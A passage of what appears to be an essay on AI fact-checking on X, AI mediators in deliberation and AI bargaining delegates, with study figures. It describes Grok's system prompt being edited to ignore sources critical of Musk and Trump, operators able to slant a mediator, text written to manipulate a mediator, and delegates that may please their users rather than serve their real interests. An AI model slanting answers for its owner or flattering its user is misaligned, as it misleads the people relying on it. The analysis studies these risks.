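For note A, the formula gives left-leaning raters 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 1.0 and right-leaning raters 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.1, which matches their ratings. The note's viewpoint explains most of its popularity, so little remains for the note term. If another 900 left-leaning raters gave note A top marks, its average would rise to 0.99 but its note term would stay at 0.15. Mass one-sided support can sway a regulator who counts emails, but it would not help the note here. Someone could still try to cheat by first building a false record of rating like the other side. De and colleagues cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system.

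The real algorithm also pulls every note term towards zero, which matters when a note has few ratings. In a simplified version with evenly balanced raters, the final note term is the original one multiplied by n / (n + 5), where n is the number of ratings and 5 is an invented value for the strength of the pull. Note B would score 0.43 and pass with 100 ratings, but it would score 0.37 and fail with 22, even if people liked it just as much.

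*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own researchers, cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But requiring agreement makes notes slow and rare. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that readers had asked Grok about and found that only 3.3% had a displayed note. Half of those notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Contributors had also written 2,981 notes confirming that questioned posts were accurate, but X displayed none of them because its rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading.

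### AI-written notes

Anyone outside the program can apply to run an AI writer. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes building one of the earliest, whose notes drew more than 700,000 views in three weeks. The AI can propose notes but can't rate them. Miller and colleagues explain that a new AI writer must first produce 50 test notes with working links and little abuse or opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, roughly the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on a similar measure but face no such test.

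Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It received posts that enough people had flagged as possibly misleading, searched the web and X for evidence, and decided whether to write a note. It skipped 29.0% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

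Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning people all rated the AI's notes higher than human-written ones. The advantage was about 10 points out of 100 among neutral raters and almost as large on the left, but only about one point on the right. The advantage also looks smaller when the same person judged both kinds of note on one post. The person rated them equally in 71.0% of those comparisons, the AI's note higher in 15.8% and the human's higher in 13.2%.

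The AI's notes were rated better, but X displayed only 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing may account for the difference. The AI had to wait for people to flag a post, whereas a human could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes appeared before the AI's. Earlier notes had more time to collect ratings, so the median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. In the simplified example above, that difference alone would put note B on opposite sides of the threshold, with a score of 0.41 if it had 51 ratings and 0.37 if it had 22.

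To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. The share that would have qualified for display was 2.40% for AI notes and 1.89% for human ones, too small a difference to rule out chance. So raters seem to like the AI's notes a little better, but the test doesn't show that X would display more of them if AI and human notes arrived at the same time. The test also measured raters' approval of the notes rather than their accuracy.

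*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in display rates. This study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes heavy regulation of online speech, covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI writers produced 31,464 of these notes. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, twice the rate for human notes. De and colleagues found a similar difference in notes from February to May 2026.

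| Study | Human notes in the comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Notes on the same posts as one AI writer's | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Purnell | All human notes over seven months | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All human notes over three months | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The results differ mainly because the two studies make different comparisons. The human notes in Purnell's comparison include hasty ones on obscure posts, while AI writers have to choose their posts carefully to keep their daily limit. X could never have displayed 17.6% of the human notes because they didn't call the post misleading. Leaving those out raises the human rate to about 10.9%. Li and Bakker's comparison is better for judging how well an AI writes, and Purnell's is better for judging how much AI writers add to the system.

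AI-written notes add a lot for the amount of raters' attention they use. Raters are scarce, and most notes, whether written by AI or humans, never get a final decision. Purnell calculates that raters submitted 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each displayed human note. In courts and tribunals, by contrast, AI has increased the workload without any clear sign that each claim is more likely to succeed. X limits how many notes a writer can submit based on how often the writer's notes succeed. This rule suits volunteers' corrections much better than it would suit claims about people's legal rights.

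The AI writers' main weakness is judging whether a post needs a note. In Purnell's data, half of the people who gave a reason for rejecting an AI note said the post didn't need one. Li and Bakker's AI writer often took jokes or opinions too literally. It did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

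Professional fact-checkers think these tools are useful but don't expect them to replace investigation. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 of them for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026). One called community-based checking "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Many thought AI could help with drafting and finding existing fact-checks, but they wanted humans to approve anything it wrote and worried that it would misinterpret local politics and languages. They have a stake in the outcome, since Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes. But their concern about contested claims is consistent with how the algorithm works, since it is least likely to display a note where people are most divided.

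X also introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026, in which Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De and colleagues found that revision made the notes more helpful, yet X displayed only 1.8% of them. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 23 for human notes, and most people who rated one version didn't return for the next. Contributors used 4.8% of suggestions to object to the use of AI. Still, 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note, so the few collaborative notes that X displayed were mostly on posts that would otherwise have had none.

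### Fewer volunteers

If people can get an answer from Grok within a minute, they have less reason to request a Community Note or spend time writing one. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that the researchers Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated this effect. They used the three months before Grok arrived on X in March 2025 to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after it arrived, requests, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection.

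Three months is a short period for projecting a trend, and the program already had trouble keeping contributors. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reported that between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note each month in 2024, and that the number fell for most of 2025. The top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes in 2024, so losing a few hundred people could greatly reduce the number of helpful notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also found weaknesses in how the program recruits and retains authors. Renault and colleagues saw a substantial fall in proposed notes after Grok's launch, but said they couldn't show from their data that Grok had caused it.

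The AI note writers don't seem to have driven away many more volunteers, at least at first. Purnell found that humans wrote roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month during the seven months when AI writers' share grew from almost nothing to 12.7%. On present evidence, the chatbot probably reduced volunteering somewhat, while the AI writers mostly added to the notes people were already writing.

Losing raters would be more serious than losing writers, because AI can write notes but X relies on human raters to decide which notes everyone sees. People who stop writing notes may well stop rating them too, and an organized faction could more easily influence a smaller group of raters.

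### Changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's owner can change its answers by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In February 2025, for example, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder of xAI, Grok's developer at the time, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

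In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to an AFP report in The Sun Malaysia. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments after an update that Musk said would make it more "politically incorrect". Greenhalgh's *on Grok, other LLMs, and epistemology* quotes The Verge's report on the incident and on a published prompt that asked for "truthful and based insights". "Based" is approving slang for views that defy political correctness.

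Tech Policy Press' *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* describes Grok as both a magistrate on X and an alter ego for Musk. Some evidence counts against the alter ego claim. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* covers a study in which Grok's answers to ten polarizing statements resembled those of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Renault and colleagues' finding that Grok more often faulted Republicans' posts would also be surprising if Musk, who has supported Republicans, were steering its answers.

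But averages are a poor test of whether an owner controls the answers. An owner who wanted to protect himself would only need to change answers on a few subjects, such as his companies or a friendly politician, and a study of ten statements or a million requests could easily miss that. The February instruction was a change of this kind. Published prompts make such changes easier to spot, but an owner can also influence a model through training, which a prompt doesn't reveal. Giving biased advice to millions of people is one way AI could help concentrate power, and a fact-checker is especially well suited to this because people ask it what to believe.

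### What crowd approval can and can't stop

Human raters have to approve each Community Note before it appears, a safeguard that Grok's replies lack. The raters have already stopped some obvious errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes two AI notes they kept from appearing, both written during Trump's second term as if he were no longer president.

An error in a rejected note can still spread, though. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note saying that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was new, and X never displayed the note to the public. But contributors can see drafts, and somebody shared a screenshot. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself.

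The safeguard matters more now because X's owner has become the main author of the notes. In November 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that the top eight had a 50.3% share by early May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that in June a single system, SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes X displayed. It runs on Grok models, including one with extra training on Community Notes data.

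The company has taken steps to limit this advantage. Its writer must pass the same tests and obey the same daily limits as any other, and both its code and the scoring algorithm are public. But X forbids outside developers to use its programming interface or its posts to train foundation models, which could make it hard for them to build an equivalent of the specially trained Grok. Of 65 accounts that began the entry process, only 19 remained active, including several run by the company itself.

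The owner could use this position to slant what people read more effectively by leaving notes out than by writing biased ones. Slanting through biased notes would be difficult, since a note that pleased only one side would get a low note term, as in the example of note A. But raters can't approve a correction that nobody has proposed, so they couldn't vote on an AI writer's decision to skip false posts by the owner's allies. X also designs the lists of posts that AI writers receive, although readers' requests largely determine what goes on them.

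Human authors are the main defence against such omissions, because they can write about any post they like. In June, 30% of posts with a displayed note had only human proposals, and 42% had only AI ones. If every AI writer stopped, at most that 42% would lose all their proposed notes. The share would probably be smaller, because some people don't write one when they see that an AI has already written a good note. This is another reason to worry about losing volunteers, since a system with many raters but few human authors could reject the owner's bad notes but might not be able to replace the ones he left out.

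X's owner also decides which kinds of notes can be displayed. Wack and Warren found that raters marked notes as helpful 60.6% of the time when the notes confirmed a post and 50.0% of the time when they called one misleading, but X displays only the second kind. The researchers traced this restriction to a setting in the public code. Unlike Grok's training, this rule is therefore visible to outsiders, but they can't change it.

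Most AI fact-checking on X bypasses crowd review. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, Grok gave about thirty direct answers for every displayed note. *Asking Grok* (2026), which examined 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about, also found that visible corrections were comparatively rare. Most readers who doubt a post get an answer from a system that one company controls, and no one else has to approve that answer.

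Routing every reply through the raters would take away the speed that makes Grok useful. It would be more practical to let readers choose among several companies' bots on equal terms, require links to sources, and have outsiders regularly ask Grok about its owner's interests. Outsiders could also check the notes for omissions. The Community Writer's code lists the accounts it uses, and X publishes every proposed note, so researchers could compare how often the Community Writer and human authors write about Musk's posts.

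## AI mediators in group deliberation

Community Notes selects corrections that people who usually disagree can accept, but somebody has to write each note first. An AI mediator collects a group's views and drafts statements that all its members may accept. This could spread power because large, scattered groups find it hard to agree on what they want. For example, two hundred tenants may all want different things from a single landlord, so a tool that makes agreement easier should help them more than it helps him. The tenants would still need somebody to act on what they agreed.

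### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that most of them had developed at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It typically serves groups of five, who never talk to one another directly:

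1. Each member writes a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the members see the leading candidates.
5. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
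6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The machine drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the members rank those too.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

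They give the Schulze method as an example of a suitable voting rule. It compares candidates two at a time. Suppose five people have these invented preferences about the voting age:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it to 16 | Try 16 in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| One | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 |

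The local trial has the fewest first choices, but it wins because it beats each other option by three to two. When no option beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

This rule finds compromises when somebody is in the middle, but it doesn't protect a minority from a firm majority. If the third person also put lowering the age first, that option would beat both others by three to two. Only the critiques and the wording of the candidates could then protect the other two members.

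### What the British experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one of them, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the experiment didn't compare the machine with professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

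The critiques seem to have helped. Between 64% and 68% of participants' final choices favoured the revised statement over the first one. People might have valued a statement more just because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements, only some of which took the critiques into account. These participants also preferred the statements that did.

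The groups also became less divided. The gap between the larger side's share and the smaller side's, which is 60 points in a group split 80 to 20, grew by about eight points on average. In one of the three main samples, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided. But they didn't have a conversation either, so the study doesn't show whether the machine reduces division more than an ordinary discussion would. Views also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from good mediation, whoever provides it, in which case AI's main advantage is that it takes seconds and costs little.

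To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used software that converts text into numbers and placed each opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated the minority's weight, w, in this formula:

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

On average, the minority made up 29% of a group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. On a line with the minority at −1 and the majority at +1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, a modest shift towards the minority. The estimate is rough, because positions on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed.

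Minorities gained influence over the wording, but participants' own opinions tended to move toward the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

### Agreement in place of argument

Some critics doubt that this process counts as deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people come to understand one another's values through arguments and emotional reactions, which they miss when they deal only with a machine. He points out that the study measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think its author is neutral.

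Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the related criticism that the design confines people to a private space and reduces their part to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also summarizes Oleart and Palomo Hernández's more political argument that technical fixes for democracy take the conflict out of politics and bypass the organizations that connect citizens with the state, such as parties and unions.

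The political argument matters most for the spread of power. A union can strike if an employer ignores its demands, but five strangers who wrote a statement by typing separately into a website may not know one another's names and have no obvious next step if a ministry ignores it.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives a later vote or negotiation a starting point. Giving opinions privately also frees people from pressure to conform. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before showing them to the group.

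Part of the disagreement is about what deliberation is for. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* argues that citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study an issue and make recommendations, also train people to listen, reason and settle disagreements. Automatic translation and transcription remove almost none of that practice. An AI-written first summary removes some, but participants can still question it. But the organization thinks that having AI make sense of what everybody said destroys what makes the exercise deliberation. By this standard, the Habermas Machine is a poor replacement for a citizens' assembly but could usefully assist one.

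AI mediation may also be better than the realistic alternative. Two hundred tenants with jobs and children are unlikely to hold a citizens' assembly about their heating, and without a mediator they may never agree on a demand.

### From five people to a thousand

The 2026 paper frames the aim of AI mediation as overcoming a trilemma that the political scientist James Fishkin described. Democracies want many people to take part, every voice to count equally and people to think carefully about the issues, but most methods achieve only two of these. Elections give millions an equal vote without requiring them to deliberate. Online forums let many people argue, but organized interests can dominate them. Citizens' assemblies combine equality with careful discussion, but for a few hundred people at most.

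A language model can read a thousand written opinions at once, more than a human mediator could reconcile, but it may not combine them well. The largest groups in the experiments had five people, and Tessler and colleagues warn that statements for much larger groups might become short and bland. It would also be hard to check that a statement drawn from a thousand opinions was faithful to them.

In one proposal, a thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and an AI mediator would find common ground at each table. It would then do the same among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect its statements at every stage.

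But a system with several stages gives power to whoever assigns the seats. If each stage simply followed its majority, six people could control a table, six tables a cluster, and six clusters the final result, so 216 well-placed people (6 × 6 × 6) could outvote the other 784. The machine writes compromises instead of just counting votes, so its results should be less extreme, and random seating would make such an outcome very unlikely. An organizer who chose the seating could still skew the result, as politicians do when they draw electoral districts in their own favour.

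Minorities may also do worse in large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models on summaries of 1,000 Americans' opinions about tariffs and about how AI had changed their lives. Every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours using AI this way, acknowledges research showing that summaries also depend on the order in which a model receives the opinions. These results don't contradict the British ones, because ordinary summaries lack the Habermas Machine's simulated election and round of critiques, but they suggest that the minority's weight of 0.36 might not hold in a group of a thousand.

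### AI delegates that deliberate for people

Even with a fast mediator, people still have to write opinions and critiques. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this work in *HABERMOLT* by giving each person an AI delegate that takes part for them. The delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those for which it judges it has enough information, and submits an opinion. It also ranks the candidate statements and can add one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, which can change whenever a new delegate joins or a user makes an edit.

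By May 2026, the public platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions. The delegates often sounded alike. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, opinions that delegates wrote unaided averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview with the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unaided opinions began with the same words. Only 33 opinions were based on interviews, and users who agreed to an interview may have had more distinctive views anyway. But longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive, so the delegates may have been filling gaps with the language model's own assumptions.

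Users could correct anything their delegates wrote, and a weekly email showed them an action to review. Only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the platform ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but anyone who never checked couldn't have noticed a mistake. Corrections applied only to future discussions, so the more active a delegate was, the more old mistakes its user would have to find and fix by hand.

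These results come from a small experiment with nothing at stake. If a government used such a system for a real decision, it could announce that 100,000 citizens had taken part when most of them hadn't read the question. The company whose model wrote the opinions would then have much of the power that citizens appeared to have gained. People who bargain over money through delegates would probably notice a bad result sooner, because it would cost them money.

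### Steering the result

Participants can try to steer a mediator by misrepresenting their views. Rankings limit the gain from exaggerating, because a participant can rank a statement no lower than last, whether they hate it or mildly dislike it. A participant could still write a more extreme opinion than they hold to pull a compromise in their direction. The Habermas Machine's design relies on participants being sincere, and Tessler and colleagues say nobody knows how well it would work once participants had something real to win. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines a more direct threat, in which a participant writes text meant to manipulate the mediator instead of stating an opinion.

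The operator of an AI mediator has more ways to steer the result than any participant. In the 2024 study, 200 people demographically representative of Britain discussed nine issues in separate small groups over three weekly sessions. On five issues, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. A biased mediator used by all the groups could produce this kind of shift.

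Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups that received more statements leaning towards one side also moved further towards that side, and found no significant relationship. This is some reassurance about accidental bias, but the test used only a little over 120 group discussions and could have missed a modest effect. It also doesn't show what would happen if an operator deliberately trained a mediator to favour one side. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models mathematically what happens when a biased AI system rewrites the opinions people exchange. In the model, the bias grows as people respond to one another's altered messages, so a slant too small to notice in any single message could still move a whole group.

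An operator can also influence the outcome through ordinary design choices. Low and colleagues gave a language model different sets of instructions and had it write one consensus statement from all the delegates' opinions under each set. Telling it to be specific raised the statements' average practicality score from about 1.6 to 3.4 out of 5. Practical statements named who should do what, while the others tended towards general principles.

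It was much less clear which statements the delegates would have preferred. Low and colleagues asked two AI models to judge, and counted only the comparisons in which a judge's answer stayed the same when the statements were reordered. One judge chose the specific statement over the ordinary one in 26% of these comparisons, and the other in 87%. An operator who picks the judge can therefore determine whether a statement is found to represent the group. Asking the members themselves, as the Habermas Machine does, is a much better check.

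### Taiwan's assembly and the law on scam advertisements

Taiwan is the most prominent case in which an AI-assisted assembly preceded a law. Scammers there had been using fake videos of celebrities to advertise bad investments. In March 2024, the government held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect the accuracy of information. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, organizers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, a rate of less than 1%. They then selected participants to match the population by age, gender and region.

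On the day, 447 people took part in 44 groups, 12 of which were made up of people with digital jobs. About 88% of participants had at least a college education, so the assembly was less representative of the population than the random invitations might suggest. AI played a smaller part than in the Habermas Machine. Stanford University's discussion platform managed speaking turns, encouraged quiet people to contribute and produced transcripts, but it didn't write a consensus statement. Participants discussed options that the organizers had prepared, put questions to experts and answered the same survey before and after the discussions.

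| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should automatically label posts containing AI-generated content | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose use of AI damages the accuracy of information | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously break the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

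Most proposals were popular before people discussed them and slightly less popular afterwards. The large fall in support for disclosing algorithms is the best sign that deliberation changed minds. The answers also left the government plenty of freedom. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility for accurate information and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least seven in ten people agreed with both.

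The ministry's report says the opinions can serve as references for the authorities, which does not commit the authorities to following them. In April, Audrey Tang, the digital minister, presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the transcript in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Google's representative responded to the request for labels by describing a YouTube labelling tool that the company had already launched in March, so the recommendation was easy for Google to welcome.

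The law that followed was binding on the companies. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reports that the cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly. The package required platforms that sell advertising to help identify and remove fraudulent content or face heavy fines or even suspension. The legislature passed it in July with little debate, which the Taipei Times (2024) took as a sign of wide agreement and public frustration with fraud.

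Tang has since said that the assembly led directly to the law, and that more than 85% of participants were happy with a bundle of policies and the rest could live with it. But the ministry's report gives results for separate proposals, not a bundle, and fraudulent advertising wasn't one of the assembly's four topics. The part of the law that best matches the assembly's results is the requirement to disclose deepfakes in advertisements, since participants strongly supported labels. The assembly probably strengthened the case for a bill that ministers were already preparing and legislators were happy to pass, but there is no good evidence that the bill would have failed without it.

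Tang also says that impersonation scam advertisements fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. If the figure is right, many potential victims gained a lot, and Taiwan's government gained power over some of the world's largest companies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs has already used the law to fine Meta over two Facebook advertisements that didn't properly disclose who had paid for them. But the legislature and the ministry used this power, and they would have had it even if the 447 participants had never met.

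### Bowling Green's residents set the agenda

In an American example, residents had more control over the topics. In early 2025, the government of Warren County, Kentucky, asked people in and around Bowling Green what they wanted the area to be like in 25 years. Residents used pol.is, the tool Buterin recommends, to submit short anonymous ideas and vote on other people's. Language models supplied by Jigsaw, a part of Google, then sorted and summarized the results.

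The organizers counted 7,890 participants, nearly 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes, or about 130 votes per person. Anyone could join, so the participants were people with the time and interest rather than a random sample. About 2,370 of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them, including bringing in more medical specialists so that patients wouldn't have to travel to Nashville.

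The results went into the county's long-term planning, but officials had no duty to adopt any of them. With more than two thousand popular ideas on the list, they could carry out a hundred they already favoured and truthfully say they had listened. A shorter list, or one that made residents choose between options such as a new clinic and lower taxes, would have put more pressure on officials because ignoring it would have been obvious.

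### Being heard and deciding

In Taiwan, the share of participants who thought their opinion mattered in their community rose by 17.3 percentage points to 60.8%, and trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%. People felt more heard, which has some value of its own, but neither assembly gave participants any power to get decisions made or blocked that they didn't already have as voters. An assembly can even strengthen the authority that holds it, because ministers can cite its support when it agrees with them and ignore its report when it doesn't.

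Companies can use deliberation in the same way. At the April meeting, Meta's representative said the company had been running public forums with Stanford since 2022. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed that programme and found that the projects shared assumptions that were rarely stated. It encouraged other forms of participation, which might come from outside the industry. A company that pays for the process can ask the public how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion without asking whether to release the chatbot.

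Authorities could give up some of this control by letting participants or an independent body choose the questions, publishing the mediator's instructions and the anonymized opinions, and letting another organization run the same opinions through a different model. Most importantly, they could promise in advance to hold a vote on each recommendation by a fixed date, or at least to explain publicly why they rejected it. Participants would then have some power over the agenda, even if officials kept the final decision.

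AI mediators could shift more power in groups that already have the right to decide. The 2026 paper mentions neighbourhood associations, school boards and charities as practical places to start. Members of a housing cooperative who agree on a repair plan, for example, can vote to adopt it and spend their own money on it that evening. They would still need to watch whoever runs the mediator, likely the chair in a small cooperative, but they can read the mediator's draft, compare it with what they wrote and vote it down.

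## AI agents that bargain and organize for individuals

Most people who share an interest, such as the customers of one bank, have no organization to decide and act for them, as a housing cooperative does for its members. Few of them will do the work of setting one up. AI delegates, which negotiate or act for their users, could do some of that work.

### Why large groups are hard to organize

The economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups have difficulty organizing in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a new rule would let five banks collect an extra $50 from each of a million customers. Each bank would gain $10 million. If a campaign for or against the rule costs $1 million, any one bank would come out ahead by paying for all of it, but no customer would spend $1 million to save $50. Each customer also has a reason to free-ride, or leave the work to others, because defeating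 the rule would help people who did nothing just as much.

Olson thought size hurts a group in three ways. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, any one member is less likely to gain enough to pay for the effort alone, and organizing costs more. AI mainly affects the cost of organizing. If agents could find the customers, explain the rule and collect their complaints for a hundredth of the price, the campaign would cost $10,000, or one cent per customer. The banks would save money too, but they could already afford to organize. Cheaper coordination should therefore help large groups most, so it is one of the more promising candidates by the test of relative gain.

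AI delegates don't get rid of free-riding. A delegate that acts only to save its user money has the same reason as its user not to contribute. Olson's remedy was to offer something that only members receive, as unions do with insurance or legal help. Delegates could make such offers easier to arrange, for example by negotiating a lower fee just for the customers who join. They could also exchange conditional promises, in which each customer agrees to change banks if 50,000 others do. This removes the risk of acting alone, but some customers would still prefer to let 50,000 others make the promise.

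### Delegates and a neutral mediator

Several organizations want to develop this kind of technology deliberately. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, imagines agents that cheaply "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" for people. The most detailed proposals come from the research organization Forethought. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes a system for automated negotiation that would work roughly like this:

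1. A delegate reads the relevant documents and asks its user what matters to them.
2. It negotiates without its user, and comes back only with important questions that it can't answer confidently.
3. A neutral mediator, run by a trusted third party, hears confidential information from each side without passing it on.
4. The mediator searches for deals that both sides would like, and the delegates bring back a proposal with an explanation of the trade-offs.

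Other tools in the series would help before and after the negotiation. One would introduce people with compatible wishes, such as tenants who want the same broken heating fixed. An AI arbitrator would settle disputes cheaply, and an AI auditor could check a landlord's maintenance records and report whether he had kept his promises, without showing tenants the full records. Forethought admits that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet, and that a delegate may please its user instead of serving the user's real interests. It suggests starting with minor matters, such as office temperature.

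Forethought calls the tools it wants "defense-favoured" because better coordination can also serve bad ends. Companies could fix prices, criminals could run larger rings, and a small group could plot a coup, especially if the tools kept their conversations secret. Matching people by what they want also poses a dilemma, because governments and companies can use widely available data for surveillance, while complete privacy can hide a conspiracy. Forethought also expects wealthy users to adopt some of the tools earlier, since negotiation among many parties could use a lot of computing power.

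Its main reply is that somebody will build these tools anyway, so careful people should start early and influence the design. This argument is stronger for some tools than for others. Plotters would have little use for a system that helps a thousand residents settle on a demand in public, but the confidential mediator, which is central to the negotiation scheme, would suit them much better.

### Good deals that still fail

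Even an honest mediator can't find every good deal. Suppose a used bicycle is worth $60 to a buyer and $50 to its seller. Neither knows the other's figure, only that it is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. A mediator asks both for their figures and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. Honest answers would produce a sale at $55. But the buyer can get a lower price by naming less than $60, and the seller can get a higher one by naming more than $50. If both do this as skilfully as possible, the buyer names about $48 and the seller about $58, so there is no sale. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can secure every worthwhile sale when both values are private and either could be the higher one, both people can walk away, and nobody subsidizes the deal. In this example, the best possible procedure completes a sale only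 if the bicycle is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. It misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

Keeping the figures confidential doesn't solve this, because people can still misstate them to the mediator. It would help if the mediator could verify the figures, for instance by reading a landlord's accounts, or if the two sides expected to deal with each other again and wanted to protect their reputations. Skilled delegates might make the problem worse. Many people give a roughly honest figure because they dislike haggling or can't work out how much to exaggerate, but a delegate could work that out every time.

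### Weaker models, worse terms

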